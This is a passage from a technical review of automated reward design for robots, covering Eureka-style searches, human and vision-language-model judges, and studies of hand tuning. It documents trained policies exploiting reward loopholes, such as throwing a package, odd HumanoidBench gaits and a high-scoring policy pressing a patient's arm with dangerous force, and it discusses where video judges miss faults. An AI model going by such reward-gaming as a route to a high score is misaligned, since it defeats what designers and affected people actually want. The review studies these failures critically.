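The yoga-ball task, in which the Go1 had to balance and walk on a 34-inch ball, had no earlier reward. The fitness function F counted the steps until the robot fell. The robot stayed up for an average of 10.7 seconds in simulation, where random pushes and changing physics made the task harder, and 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, where a person held it on a horizontal leash to catch it if it fell. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it once stayed up for more than four minutes, and it coped with grass, kicks to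 the ball and slow deflation.

The search raised the weight on smooth movement, although F did not measure smoothness. The weight was 0.1 in an early reward, 0.5 in GPT-4's revision and 1.0 in the final version, which also penalized large actions. GPT-4 made the first increase after reading the training statistics, and the average score during training rose from 115 to 407 steps. The revision also changed the height term, so the higher smoothness weight may not have caused the improvement. Still, jerky movement makes a robot fall off a ball, so F indirectly favored smoothness in this task.

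The rest of the final reward gives up to 2 points per step for feet near the top of the ball and about 1.5 for staying high enough. Both formulas change little over distances of a few tens of centimetres, so the robot in effect earns roughly 3.4 points for every step it stays up, minus the two penalties on its actions. GPT-4 labeled the constants that make the formulas so flat as fine-tuned.

### What a few runs cannot show

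Ma and colleagues trained each running configuration with three random seeds. The human design's speeds had a spread of 0.44 metres per second, so the average of its three runs is uncertain by about 0.25. DrEureka's average lead of 0.34 could therefore be partly or wholly noise. The best policy's lead of 0.51 is larger, but the researchers chose that policy for its speed on the robot. They tested it again on artificial turf, on a sidewalk and with socks on the robot's feet, and it matched or beat the human design in every condition.

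The difference between 0 and 1.21 metres per second is much too large to be noise between runs, but it comes from comparing only one finished reward from each search. Another Eureka search, without the instruction, might have found a reward that trained the robot to walk, and another DrEureka search, with the instruction, might have found one that left it falling. Repeating both searches five times, as in the original Eureka experiments, would show how much the instruction reliably contributes.

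Small samples are especially poor at detecting rare failures. If a robot completes three runs without falling, its true chance of falling could still be as high as 63 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. A five-metre run at DrEureka's average speed also lasts about three seconds, too short for a motor to overheat or a gear to wear.

The trials also scored the robot by speed and distance, as F does, although the floor and motors were real. A hardware trial of this kind reveals faults that stop the robot, such as the dragging hip. It cannot reveal that a fast, reliable gait is noisy, wasteful or hard on the joints unless someone measures those things too.

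### Later tests on hardware

Most later systems use the robot to demonstrate a policy already chosen in simulation. *AURA* (2025), which uses language models to write whole training curricula, tested selected policies qualitatively on a humanoid 0.6 metres tall. Such a demonstration shows that transfer is possible but not how often the method achieves it. *AnyBipe*, by Yao, He and colleagues, is a system for two-legged robots in which a language model writes the reward and supervises training, evaluation and deployment. *ROOT* (2026) used a real quadruped only to check that a finished trot still worked after transfer.

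In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), a GPT agent revises a robot's reference motion, its reward, or both, with at most three training trials per task. The researchers built and physically tested one of the robots GPT had designed, a gorilla. They scored finished policies by measures independent of every method's reward, such as how far a walking robot strayed from its heading and how much its feet slipped. A robot can walk fast even when its feet slip, so such measures can reveal faults that a speed score misses.

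*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) applies some of the safety requirements when it selects rewards. It uses one pretrained humanoid controller that can respond to a new reward without further training, so testing each candidate reward takes only a batch of simulated attempts. A language model revises the reward's stages and terms, and CMA-ES tunes the weights and thresholds. The search ranks candidates using a verifier with several criteria, which for kicking a box to a mark include staying upright and keeping the hands off the box. A new candidate replaces the current best only if it outperforms it by more than the usual variation between runs.

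The language model can read the verifier but cannot change it during the search. A language model also helps write the verifier from the task request, so a requirement missing from both the request and the verifier would go unnoticed. Xu and colleagues ran the resulting skills on a physical Unitree G1, which used only its own sensors.

A reward can also be tested on real data without letting a new policy control the robot. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) recorded people operating a real robot by remote control, with equal numbers of successes and failures, and calculated the average reward per time step for each recording. Rewards that a language model had written without any search ranked the success above the failure in only 54 percent of pairs on average, barely better than chance. CARD screens rewards in a similar way, using simulated attempts. Testing rewards on recorded attempts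 is safe and needs few resources, but it cannot reveal loopholes that appear only when a policy is trained on the reward.

### Using the robot during the search

If F were measured on the real robot, a search could no longer exploit errors in the simulator. The main obstacle is that many candidates are dangerous to test, like the policies that tripped the Go1's motor protection. Time is a smaller problem, since testing eighty candidates three times each would take eight hours at two minutes per run, including the reset.

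Ma and colleagues tried two searches of this kind, though only over the randomization ranges. Both used DrEureka's reward and, like DrEureka, had sixteen trials on the robot. In each of four rounds, the cross-entropy method drew four sets of ranges, tested the resulting policies and shifted its sampling toward the best. Bayesian optimization began with eight random sets and then chose eight more, one at a time.

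| Method | Speed on the robot (m/s) | Time taken (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 3 |
| Cross-entropy method, within the tolerated limits | 1.46 ± 0.12 | 10 |
| Bayesian optimization, within the tolerated limits | 1.28 ± 0.62 | 20 |
| Random ranges within the tolerated limits | 0.98 ± 0.45 | not reported |
| Cross-entropy method, without the limits | 0.00 | not reported |

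The two optimizers had little chance to do well. Thirteen properties, each with a lower and an upper end, give up to 26 numbers to tune, far too many for sixteen trials. The Bayesian search also selected trials using μ + βσ with β = 5, which strongly favors untested settings and leaves few trials for improving on good ones. The result shows that a language model's first guesses are valuable when trials are scarce. With more trials, the optimizers might well match the language model.

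*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets coding agents work directly on real two-armed robots. The agents rewrite training code and control programs, and a program that checks for success replaces F. Agents first write this check from a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and people review it. The check then stays fixed while other agents try to raise the success rate. For threading a zip tie, it uses two camera views, because from one angle the strap can seem to pass through the head when it does not. Leaving the safe operating region counts as an immediate failure, so a policy cannot raise its score by ignoring that limit.

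Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents on a block-pushing task. All three solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real version. With more varied training methods, the system reached 99 percent success on several delicate tasks. However, each attempt allowed up to eight retries, and a robot that succeeded in only 44 percent of independent tries would also reach 99 percent within eight. The pin-insertion task required fifty successes in a row, which is much stronger evidence than three clean runs. By the same standard as before, fifty straight successes limit the plausible failure rate to about 6 percent.

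*SimEX* (2026) needs only about ten minutes on the robot because it uses each physical trial to correct the simulator. Its agent then diagnoses the failure and screens possible repairs in the corrected simulation. The agent writes control programs, but a reward search could do the same. If a dragging gait failed on the real floor, the search could adjust the simulator's contact physics until the gait also failed in simulation, and F would then penalize it. A hot motor or a worn gear would affect F only if the simulator modeled the damage and the damage slowed the robot.

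## Judgments of the resulting behavior by people and by video models

Someone has to look at the behavior of a robot with high fitness to find out whether it is what the designers want. Ma and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with Eureka's humanoid. They pointed out that some open-ended tasks have no fitness function F, and tried a version of Eureka in which a person's comments replace the automatic training statistics.

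In this version, GPT-4 proposes one reward at a time, PPO trains a humanoid with it, and a person watches the result and describes what should change. The researchers kept the comments colloquial so that giving them would require no knowledge of reinforcement learning. Each round has only one candidate, so there is nothing to rank and F plays no part in the search.

Twenty students who had not worked on the project then compared two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with human comments and one of the best humanoid from ordinary Eureka. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, although it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

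If the viewers' preference stands in for the designer's true value, the search gamed F, because selecting by F produced a faster humanoid that people liked less. But all 20 people judged the same pair of videos, so their agreement, though good evidence about those two policies, is little help in estimating how often a search on F goes wrong in this way.

### People as the fitness function

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) used human preferences to rank candidate rewards. They argue that Eureka has a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who could write a good measure of driving could write a good reward for it about as easily. People who can do neither can still tell which of two cars drives better.

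The search runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards, and the program distributes them at random among 13 separate groups, called islands.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy under each reward.
3. Ten evaluators each watch 20 pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds long. They pick the better video or declare a tie, and tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work.
4. A rating system turns these choices into F.
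5. GPT-4 writes 16 more rewards. For each, it either changes one term of an existing reward or combines good terms from two rewards on the same island, and it sees the evaluators' comments on them.
6. A new reward joins its island only if its F is at least the island's average. Now and then, rewards move between islands.

The islands preserve different kinds of reward, which Eureka would discard.

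The ratings are Elo ratings. Every policy starts at 1500, and after each comparison

new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

expected result = 1/(1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A win between equals is worth 16 points. If a policy rated 1500 beats one rated 1600, its expected result was 0.36, so it gains about 20.

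Seven generations take 1,400 comparisons. Hazra and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car, a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door. The car had to drive for 1,000 steps without crashing, at 9 to 10.5 metres per second and close to the center of the road. They also ran Eureka with the same kind of human feedback, and ran both methods with a hand-written F and automatic statistics in place of that feedback. The researchers set the four term weights in the expert driving reward by trying 17 combinations, for which the hand-written F ranged from 0.26 to 0.65.

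A fresh group of evaluators then compared the best policies:

| Method | What ranked the rewards | Driving | Humanoid | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | | 1586 | | |
| REvolve | People | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic | Hand-written F | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | People | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic | Hand-written F | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert reward | | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

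The version ranked by people scored higher with both search methods on all three tasks. The gaps are moderate, corresponding to winning between 57 and 67 percent of comparisons. The human driver and REvolve's car were 11 points apart, less than a single win against an equal opponent earns, so the evaluators could hardly tell the two apart.

REvolve with human feedback also scored higher on the hand-written F than the automatic version that selected by F, and the same was true of Eureka. This was probably because the ticked boxes gave GPT-4 better information about what to fix, and it suggests that F and the evaluators' preferences were not opposed. The humanoid F was also harder to exploit than the one in the original Eureka experiments, since it gave zero to any humanoid that fell within 1,000 steps. The experiments used only two random seeds, but on these tasks high fitness and the behavior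 people wanted mostly occurred together.

The F for driving can also differ from human judgment. Hazra and colleagues trained new cars under the finished rewards in two unfamiliar settings, one of them with heavy traffic. There a human driver completed all 1,000 steps and scored a fitness of 0.75. REvolve's car scored 0.68, even though its drives averaged only 135 steps. This F scores speed and road position at each step, and the figures suggest that it averages these scores over only the steps driven, so a crash lowers it only a little. People who saw how those drives ended would rate the two drivers much further apart.

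As a fitness function, human preference measures what a person notices in about half a minute of video. Using fresh evaluators for the final ratings guards against the quirks of the first group, but both groups watched the same kind of clip and would usually miss a crash that happens once in ten minutes. REvolve's strong showing in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* isn't evidence about the value of human judges, because that comparison ran REvolve with an automatic score.

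### A video judge in place of people

Lee and colleagues used a vision-language model, GPT-5, as the judge in their Reward Design Agent (RDA). In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid must walk to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target. The benchmark counted this as a success because it measures success by where the package ends up.

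GPT-5 also wrote Eureka's rewards in this experiment, from the same instruction, including the part about contact. In DrEureka's running trial, a detailed instruction in the prompt had been enough to produce a working gait. Here the instruction did not prevent the throw, and the success rate did not penalize throwing.

RDA divides the instruction into subtasks, with seven for the package task. GPT-5 then receives 20 images from each of three attempts by each policy, along with the values of the reward terms. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and the fitness function F is the average of these scores. It also describes what went wrong, then rewrites at most one subtask and revises the reward.

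In an early round, the humanoid pushed the package to the target by leaning its chest against it. GPT-5 gave half marks for the subtask of placing both hands on the package. The next reward multiplied the term for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing with the chest earned almost nothing. Over five rounds, a separate rating of how well the humanoid followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Its success rate had already reached 100 percent by the second round, so a search based only on success would have had nothing left to improve.

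The separate rating, which Lee and colleagues call alignment, came from an older model, GPT-4.1. It watched five videos of each policy and rated each video four times from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. These are the results on all 16 tasks:

| Tasks | Measure | RDA | Eureka | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks (ManiSkill) | Success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
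| | Alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 4 humanoid tasks (HumanoidBench) | Success | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| | Alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

The paper's text gives 0.08 and 0.25 for the reference reward on the humanoid tasks, but its results for the individual tasks average to the figures shown here.

RDA's lead in alignment on the twelve tabletop tasks comes from two of them. One is plugging in a charger, which Eureka never managed. The other is standing a peg upright, where Eureka succeeded every time but scored only 0.46 on alignment, so its policy apparently completed the task in a way that the instruction did not describe. On the other ten tasks, Eureka's average alignment was slightly higher than RDA's.

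GPT-4.1 clearly erred on the humanoid basketball task, where it gave RDA's policy an alignment of 1.00 despite a success rate of zero. It was supposed to give full marks only to videos in which the robot did everything as intended, including reaching the goal. Lee and colleagues explain that the reward for catching the ball kept the humanoid from learning to throw it at the basket. Without this task, RDA's lead over Eureka on the humanoid tasks falls from 0.23 to 0.14.

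RDA's policies also had an alignment of 1.00 on the charger task, but a third of their attempts failed the success test, which requires the charger to be within 5 millimetres of its final position. A video judge could easily miss an error of that size. The package result is more reliable, because a thrown package looks very different from a pushed one. RDA and Eureka delivered the package about equally often, with success rates of 1.00 and 0.95, but RDA's alignment was 0.67 and Eureka's was 0.29.

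Lee and colleagues also added the parts of RDA to Eureka one at a time, on the charger and package tasks. Starting each policy from the best earlier one raised average alignment from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding a model's video analysis of the behavior produced nearly all the improvement in alignment, raising it to 0.82, and increased success from 0.55 to 0.83. Dividing the instruction into subtasks then raised alignment to 0.84.

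### When measured gait and judged gait disagree

*ROOT* (October 2026) applies video feedback to particular styles of movement, such as a trot or a crab's crawl. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the rewards, and Gemini 3.1 Pro watches video of each policy and describes how it falls short of the request. The search stores every attempt in a tree, so it can go back to an earlier reward when later changes make things worse. Finally, it compares the descriptions of all the policies and returns the policy that seems to match the request best.

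Three other vision-language models graded the finished policies from 1 to 5 for posture and leg coordination. The researchers also calculated a score from the simulator's records. For the two running tasks, this score is the average speed times the share of time survived, and for the rest it is a measure of gait accuracy. The table compares ROOT with two of its five competitors. Each cell gives the measured score, then the judges' rating.

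| Robot and task | ROOT | Text2Reward | Language to Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, trot | 87%, 4.67 | 78%, 4.50 | 10%, 4.61 |
| Quadruped, pace | 78%, 4.50 | 78%, 4.39 | 14%, 4.39 |
| Quadruped, canter | 71%, 3.61 | 68%, 2.72 | 1%, 2.22 |
| Ant, sideways crab-crawl | 48%, 4.44 | 65%, 2.72 | 32%, 3.67 |
| Ant, spider-creep | 36%, 3.89 | 16%, 3.56 | 35%, 3.56 |
| Hopper, fast hopping | 1.82, 3.56 | 0.73, 1.33 | 0.75, 2.11 |
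| Half-cheetah, fast running | 6.99, 4.33 | 7.08, 4.11 | 6.50, 4.33 |

ROOT's average rating over the seven tasks was 4.14, and the best competitor, Language to Rewards, averaged 3.56. However, ratings can be high even when the behavior is inaccurate. Language to Rewards had a trotting accuracy of 10 percent, but the judges rated its trot almost as highly as ROOT's. LAPP, a method that learns from a language model's preferences, had a trotting accuracy of zero, and the judges still gave its trot a rating of 3.94.

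Part of the disagreement may come from the accuracy measure. For trotting and pacing, it multiplies scores for survival, speed, footfall pattern and smoothness. A robot that trots correctly at the wrong speed can therefore have an accuracy near zero, even though the judges were not asked to grade speed. The researchers conclude that the ratings cannot show whether the legs are moving in the right pattern.

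Measured accuracy and the judges' ratings conflict most on the crab-crawl. Text2Reward's ant scored 65 percent on accuracy and ROOT's scored 48, but the judges gave Text2Reward's ant 2.72 and ROOT's 4.44. The request was for an ant that crawls sideways like a crab with its body low and stable. The accuracy measure checks whether the legs on the same side move together while the ant travels sideways, which was not part of the request, and it seems to leave out how low the body is. It also counts a foot as touching the ground whenever it is less than 5 centimetres up, so it could be wrong about an ant that crawls low and barely lifts its feet.

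A search using this accuracy measure as F would have selected Text2Reward's ant. The judges' preference was probably closer to what the request meant, and human ratings give it some support. When people compared ROOT's policy with a competitor's on the crab-crawl, spider-creep and canter, they chose ROOT's in 51 to 63 percent of comparisons, depending on the task.

This support is weak. A rate of 51 percent is practically even, and the competitors included some very poor policies, such as Eureka's, which was less than 2 percent accurate on each of the three tasks. The percentages also leave out ties. If raters saw no difference in half of the comparisons, a preference of 63 percent would mean they chose ROOT's policy in fewer than a third of all comparisons. The researchers do not report how many people took part. They also pooled the five competitors, so the result does not show whether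 people preferred ROOT's crab-crawl to Text2Reward's.

Removing parts of ROOT provides better evidence for video feedback. Removing its record of earlier attempts lowered average gait accuracy on the same three tasks from 51 to 11 percent, and removing the video feedback as well lowered it to 2 percent. The search never used gait accuracy to choose a policy, so the drop does not simply reflect agreement between two models' outputs. However, each figure comes from one finished policy per task, and the researchers did not test removing video feedback alone.

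### Two raters and 257 clips

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked its benchmark scores against human judgment. Two of its researchers rated 257 clips of policies from the compared methods, without knowing which method produced each clip. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and, for most clips, how natural the behavior looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected a robot to do the task. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

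| Suite | Clips | Rank correlation | 95% interval | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The raters mostly agreed with the benchmark score on Meta-World, but not on the other suites. On Assistax, the raters were too generous. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but from that camera distance they often could not see whether the tool was touching the target. On HumanoidBench, the score was too high because the reference reward gives credit for upright forward movement that the raters did not accept as walking or crawling. The correlation there is low partly because nearly all the human ratings were near the bottom of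 the scale, which leaves little variation to compare.

Nine of the 67 learned humanoid policies scored above 75 percent on the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Most of the methods on this suite used that reward as their fitness function.

The researchers then tested whether the strange movements came from the reward or from the learning algorithm. They programmed two behaviors by hand, hopping while facing backward and rocking in place, which scored about as well as the nine learned policies. The reward therefore has loopholes that even hand-programmed behaviors can exploit.

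It is less clear that the search made the humanoids' movement worse. Of the 73 naturalness ratings on this suite, 70 were the lowest possible, so policies with a low F looked just as odd as those with a high F. The study has no clips of humanoids trained directly on the reference reward. If those flail too, the learning algorithm and the reference reward are enough to explain the flailing without the search. The ratings do show that a high F on these tasks is not evidence of a normal gait.

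An odd gait may also be harmless, but one Assistax policy that scratched a patient's arm at one point pressed on it with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. That is enough to cause severe pain by the international standard for robots that work beside people, yet this policy too scored at least 75 percent by the reference reward. Part of the peak force may be an artifact, since simulated contacts can produce brief, unrealistic forces.

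The reference reward for Assistax includes terms for contact force, but a sum over 1,000 steps may barely reflect a single step with crushing force. If the force term can subtract at most one point per step, that step lowers a total of hundreds of points by only one. To catch such a step, F would have to count the highest force in the whole attempt, or fail any attempt that exceeds a force limit.

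Across all the suites, the raters judged that 75 clips showed a completed task and that 11 of these (15 percent) also looked clearly unnatural. That percentage is a rough estimate and depends on the rater. On clips that both raters saw, their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Both raters also knew what the study was testing.

### Whether a video judge solves the problem

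A search that ranks its candidates by a video judge will favor whatever earns high ratings, so a final grade from the same judge would be as uninformative as Eureka's final scores on F. The studies described above avoided the simplest form of this mistake:

| Study | What guided or ranked the search | What graded the results |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Eureka with comments | A person's comments | 20 other people |
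| Hazra and colleagues | Groups of 10 evaluators | New evaluators and a hand-written F |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5, which also wrote the rewards | GPT-4.1 and the benchmark's success test |
| *ROOT* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Three other models, human raters and simulator records |
| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, RDA and ERA-U | Claude Opus 5, which also wrote the rewards | Benchmark scores and two human raters |

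Changing the model removes the quirks of a particular judge, and adding judges reduces random errors, but neither helps with faults that no judge can see on video. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the grader to reduce bias, but it worked from the same kind of evidence as GPT-5: a series of images and the instruction. If a humanoid pushes the package with dangerous force, both models may give it full marks, and so may a person.

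The BIRD researchers measured how far Claude Opus 5's ratings were from the benchmark score on the clips that people had rated. The human raters' average error was about 0.23 for poor, middling and good policies alike. Opus 5 did as well as people on poor policies and slightly better on middling ones, but its error on good policies was about 0.42. For comparison, always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. Part of Opus 5's error may be justified because the benchmark score is unreliable on some suites, but the human raters watched the same clips and stayed much closer to the score.

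This weakness matters in a search because the search improves its candidates until most of the leading ones are good. In the earlier example of eighty candidates, quality and noise varied equally, and half of the winner's apparent lead was luck. If a judge's errors are twice as large as the real differences between good policies, four-fifths of the lead is luck, and the winner's true quality falls from about 1.7 to 1.1. Asking the judge several times helps only if its errors change from one answer to the next.

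A video judge also receives only a small part of the video. In BIRD it received 20 frames from each attempt, or one for every 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode. If the robot takes 50 control steps a second, that is one frame per second, and a walking robot can take two strides between frames. A judge could recognize a crouch or a fall from such images but would have trouble with a limp and could miss a sudden blow. Opus 5 also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. The researchers noticed this only when people looked at the clips, and they then rendered those clips again.

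BIRD suggests giving the judge whatever numbers the task depends on, such as speed for a running task. ERA-U's judge already receives data on the robot's state, and the judges in ROOT receive facts about falls from the simulator. RDA gives its judge the values of the reward terms, which is riskier because the judge then relies on labels that the same model wrote. In the package task, GPT-5 cited a low value of the hand-contact term as evidence of weak contact. The code for that term measures how close each hand is to a point on the back of the package, not contact force, so a hand hovering there would score as well as one pressing firmly.

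A judge could have caught the scratching policy only if someone had thought to include the peak force in the numbers it was given. A designer who knows to include peak force can also limit it directly in F, where the check is exact and takes almost no computation. A video judge is more useful for visible faults that nobody listed beforehand, such as a thrown package or a chest leaning on a box.

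## Surveys and case records of reward tuning by people and by coding agents

Whether automation moves gaming from the policy to the search depends partly on what the search replaces, which is usually a person who changes a weight, retrains the robot and looks at the result. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward within the past year, half of them most recently for a robotics task, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Twenty-two of the 24 had refined the reward by trial and error.

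In the Eureka paper, Ma and colleagues also cite this survey as finding that 89 percent of practitioners considered their rewards suboptimal. The share was probably slightly lower. Respondents could tick several answers to a question about suboptimal behavior, and 89 percent is the share of ticks, 31 of 35, that were for some form of "yes". Four people ticked "no", so if all 24 respondents answered, 20 of them, or 83 percent, had seen such behavior. Seven had caught a policy exploiting a loophole and had changed the reward to close it.

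The survey also asked how people judged their rewards during tuning:

| Method | Respondents, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Watching the policy after training | 18 |
| Plotting a performance measure | 15 |
| Watching the policy during training | 12 |
| Plotting the return from the reward under revision | 6 |
| Scoring example behaviors | 2 |

### Hand tuning as an outer search

Tuning a reward by hand is also an outer search, and like Eureka's search, it often builds on the latest version of the reward. The person doing the tuning uses their own opinion of the result as F, and usually doesn't write it down.

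Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found the same practice in research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and corresponded with many of the researchers. All eight teams that described their design process started from a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms until the car drove acceptably.

If F is not written down, the designer can add criteria to it during the search. Margolis and colleagues did this when they saw their robot crouch and lean and decided that posture mattered. Knox and colleagues accept this kind of tuning because the designer has learned something about what the task requires. They object to changing the definition of the task just to help a particular algorithm learn it.

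Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving rewards, and they suggest that the designers had probably found and removed them while tuning. But watching a policy is a poor way to check how a reward treats rare events, because a designer could see many good drives without noticing that the crash penalty was too small. If a successful trip earns 10, a crash earns −50 and staying parked earns 0, the reward favors driving over parking whenever fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues applied this kind of test to published rewards and found at least one that would favor driving even if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

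An automated search with a narrow F therefore ignores faults that a designer watching the robot would have noticed. If the designer was only reading a speed curve, automating the search loses very little and allows many more rewards to be tried.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

To study hand tuning directly, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to solve a version of the hungry-and-thirsty animal problem from Singh and colleagues. Participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and chose a learning algorithm and its settings. They knew that F was the number of time steps, out of 200, on which the animal was not hungry, so the difficulty was in finding a good reward, not in choosing the goal.

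They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Sixteen of the 30, or 53 percent, submitted a reward that failed to specify the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid the best policy under that reward was not the best by F. One participant chose these values:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Fed, but thirsty | −0.35 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 |

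The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look sensible as ratings of the four states. The animal earns 0.3 at every step this way and never risks the penalties for thirst. Of the experts, 83 percent designed their rewards by rating how good each state was, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time.

An automated search that computed F would reject this reward, because an animal that only drinks is always hungry. Other mistakes depended on the layout. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the experts' rewards specified the task correctly, but only 47 percent did when food and water were in opposite corners. An automated search that tested only the easy layout would also have accepted the rewards that failed in the harder one.

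Booth and colleagues also found that people overfit their rewards to a learning algorithm. They retrained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. Of the 22 participants whose rewards they could assess this way, 15 (68 percent) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice under at least one algorithm, meaning a lead of 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. This standard is fairly easy to meet, since any discarded reward could count under any of the three algorithms, but some of the differences were very large. With the algorithm DDQN, an agent trained on one participant's discarded reward accumulated about 138,000 fed steps, compared with about 1,000 for the reward that replaced it.

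In a larger experiment without human participants, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by F, with ten training runs for each, and ranked them again after changing the discount factor or the learning rate. They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12. At a correlation of 0.07, only about 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs of rewards keep the same order, if there are no ties. For 107 rewards written by the participants, the correlations between the rankings from four learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

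Noise probably accounts for some of this disagreement, because ten runs cannot reliably rank thousands of rewards that perform almost equally well. It cannot explain the extreme cases, which Booth and colleagues ran another 1,000 times. Over a full training run, one reward produced between 5,000 and 20,000 fed steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8. Booth and colleagues conclude that tuning a reward first and the other settings afterwards, as Chiang and colleagues did with their navigation robot, may give worse results than tuning them together.

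The task did not require a tuned reward, since all the available algorithms could learn directly from F. Of the 107 rewards, F itself worked best with both PPO and the related algorithm A2C, yet 97 percent of the experts added other incentives. These results come from a small grid world, and a walking robot may well need the extra terms.

### Checking a reward against ranked behaviors

A designer can make part of an unwritten F explicit by ranking examples of behavior. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such a ranking into a score for rewards, called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one attempt. The program adds up the reward that each trajectory would earn, with later rewards discounted as usual, and compares the resulting order with the person's:

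coefficient = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Their example uses the driving reward above, with 10 for success, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. A risky driver who succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks risky driving above parking. A person would probably prefer the parked car. Success, risky driving, parking and crashing make six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches the person's on five of them. The coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. This check can expose a bad crash penalty before anyone trains a car on it.

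The coefficient does not weight disagreements by severity, so a reward that ranks one dangerous behavior wrongly can score as well as one that swaps two nearly identical drives.

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty animal, sometimes with the coefficient and sometimes without it. They could consult a ranking of 12 trajectories that was presented as an expert's but was computed from F.

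| Information shown | Better reward chosen | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Practitioners who saw only the rewards did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With the coefficient, practitioners also took about half as long on average, but the difference was not statistically significant and the measured times excluded the time needed to produce a ranking.

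In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting eight term weights for a simulated moon lander. One of the researchers had marked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of clips, and the practitioners could review 15 of these pairs. Everyone saw the total reward that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, which updated after every change.

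The researchers then trained policies on each person's final weights. Policies trained on weights tuned with the coefficient landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for weights tuned without it. People who used the coefficient also reported a 30 percent lower workload. The number of adjustments was similar, at 44 with the coefficient and 50 without.

The direction of the result is encouraging, but the groups are so small that a single different outcome in either would change the percentages a lot. For the five people without the coefficient, the average success rate and its standard error are both 0.20, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. In the other group, perhaps four of six rewards worked well.

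Landing success is a useful check because it is measured on newly trained policies, while the coefficient depends only on existing clips. With eight weights and a few dozen clips, a reward may rank every pair as the person did and still have a loophole that appears only when a policy trains on it. CARD's screening of rewards on stored attempts has the same limit. The 2025 paper recommends varied trajectories for this reason, and its researchers collected theirs from policies partly trained under different rewards.

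The second paper goes on to remove the hand tuning. Its method, Soft-TAC, learns the reward from a person's choices by maximizing the average of

y × tanh(α × (total reward of first clip − total reward of second clip))

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first clip and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the score responds to differences. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, one mistaken choice has only a limited effect. On three simulated tasks, policies trained on these rewards did at least as well as policies trained on rewards learned by the standard method. The person's choices then serve as a written F, although one that covers only what the clips show.

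### A coding agent tunes a quadruped

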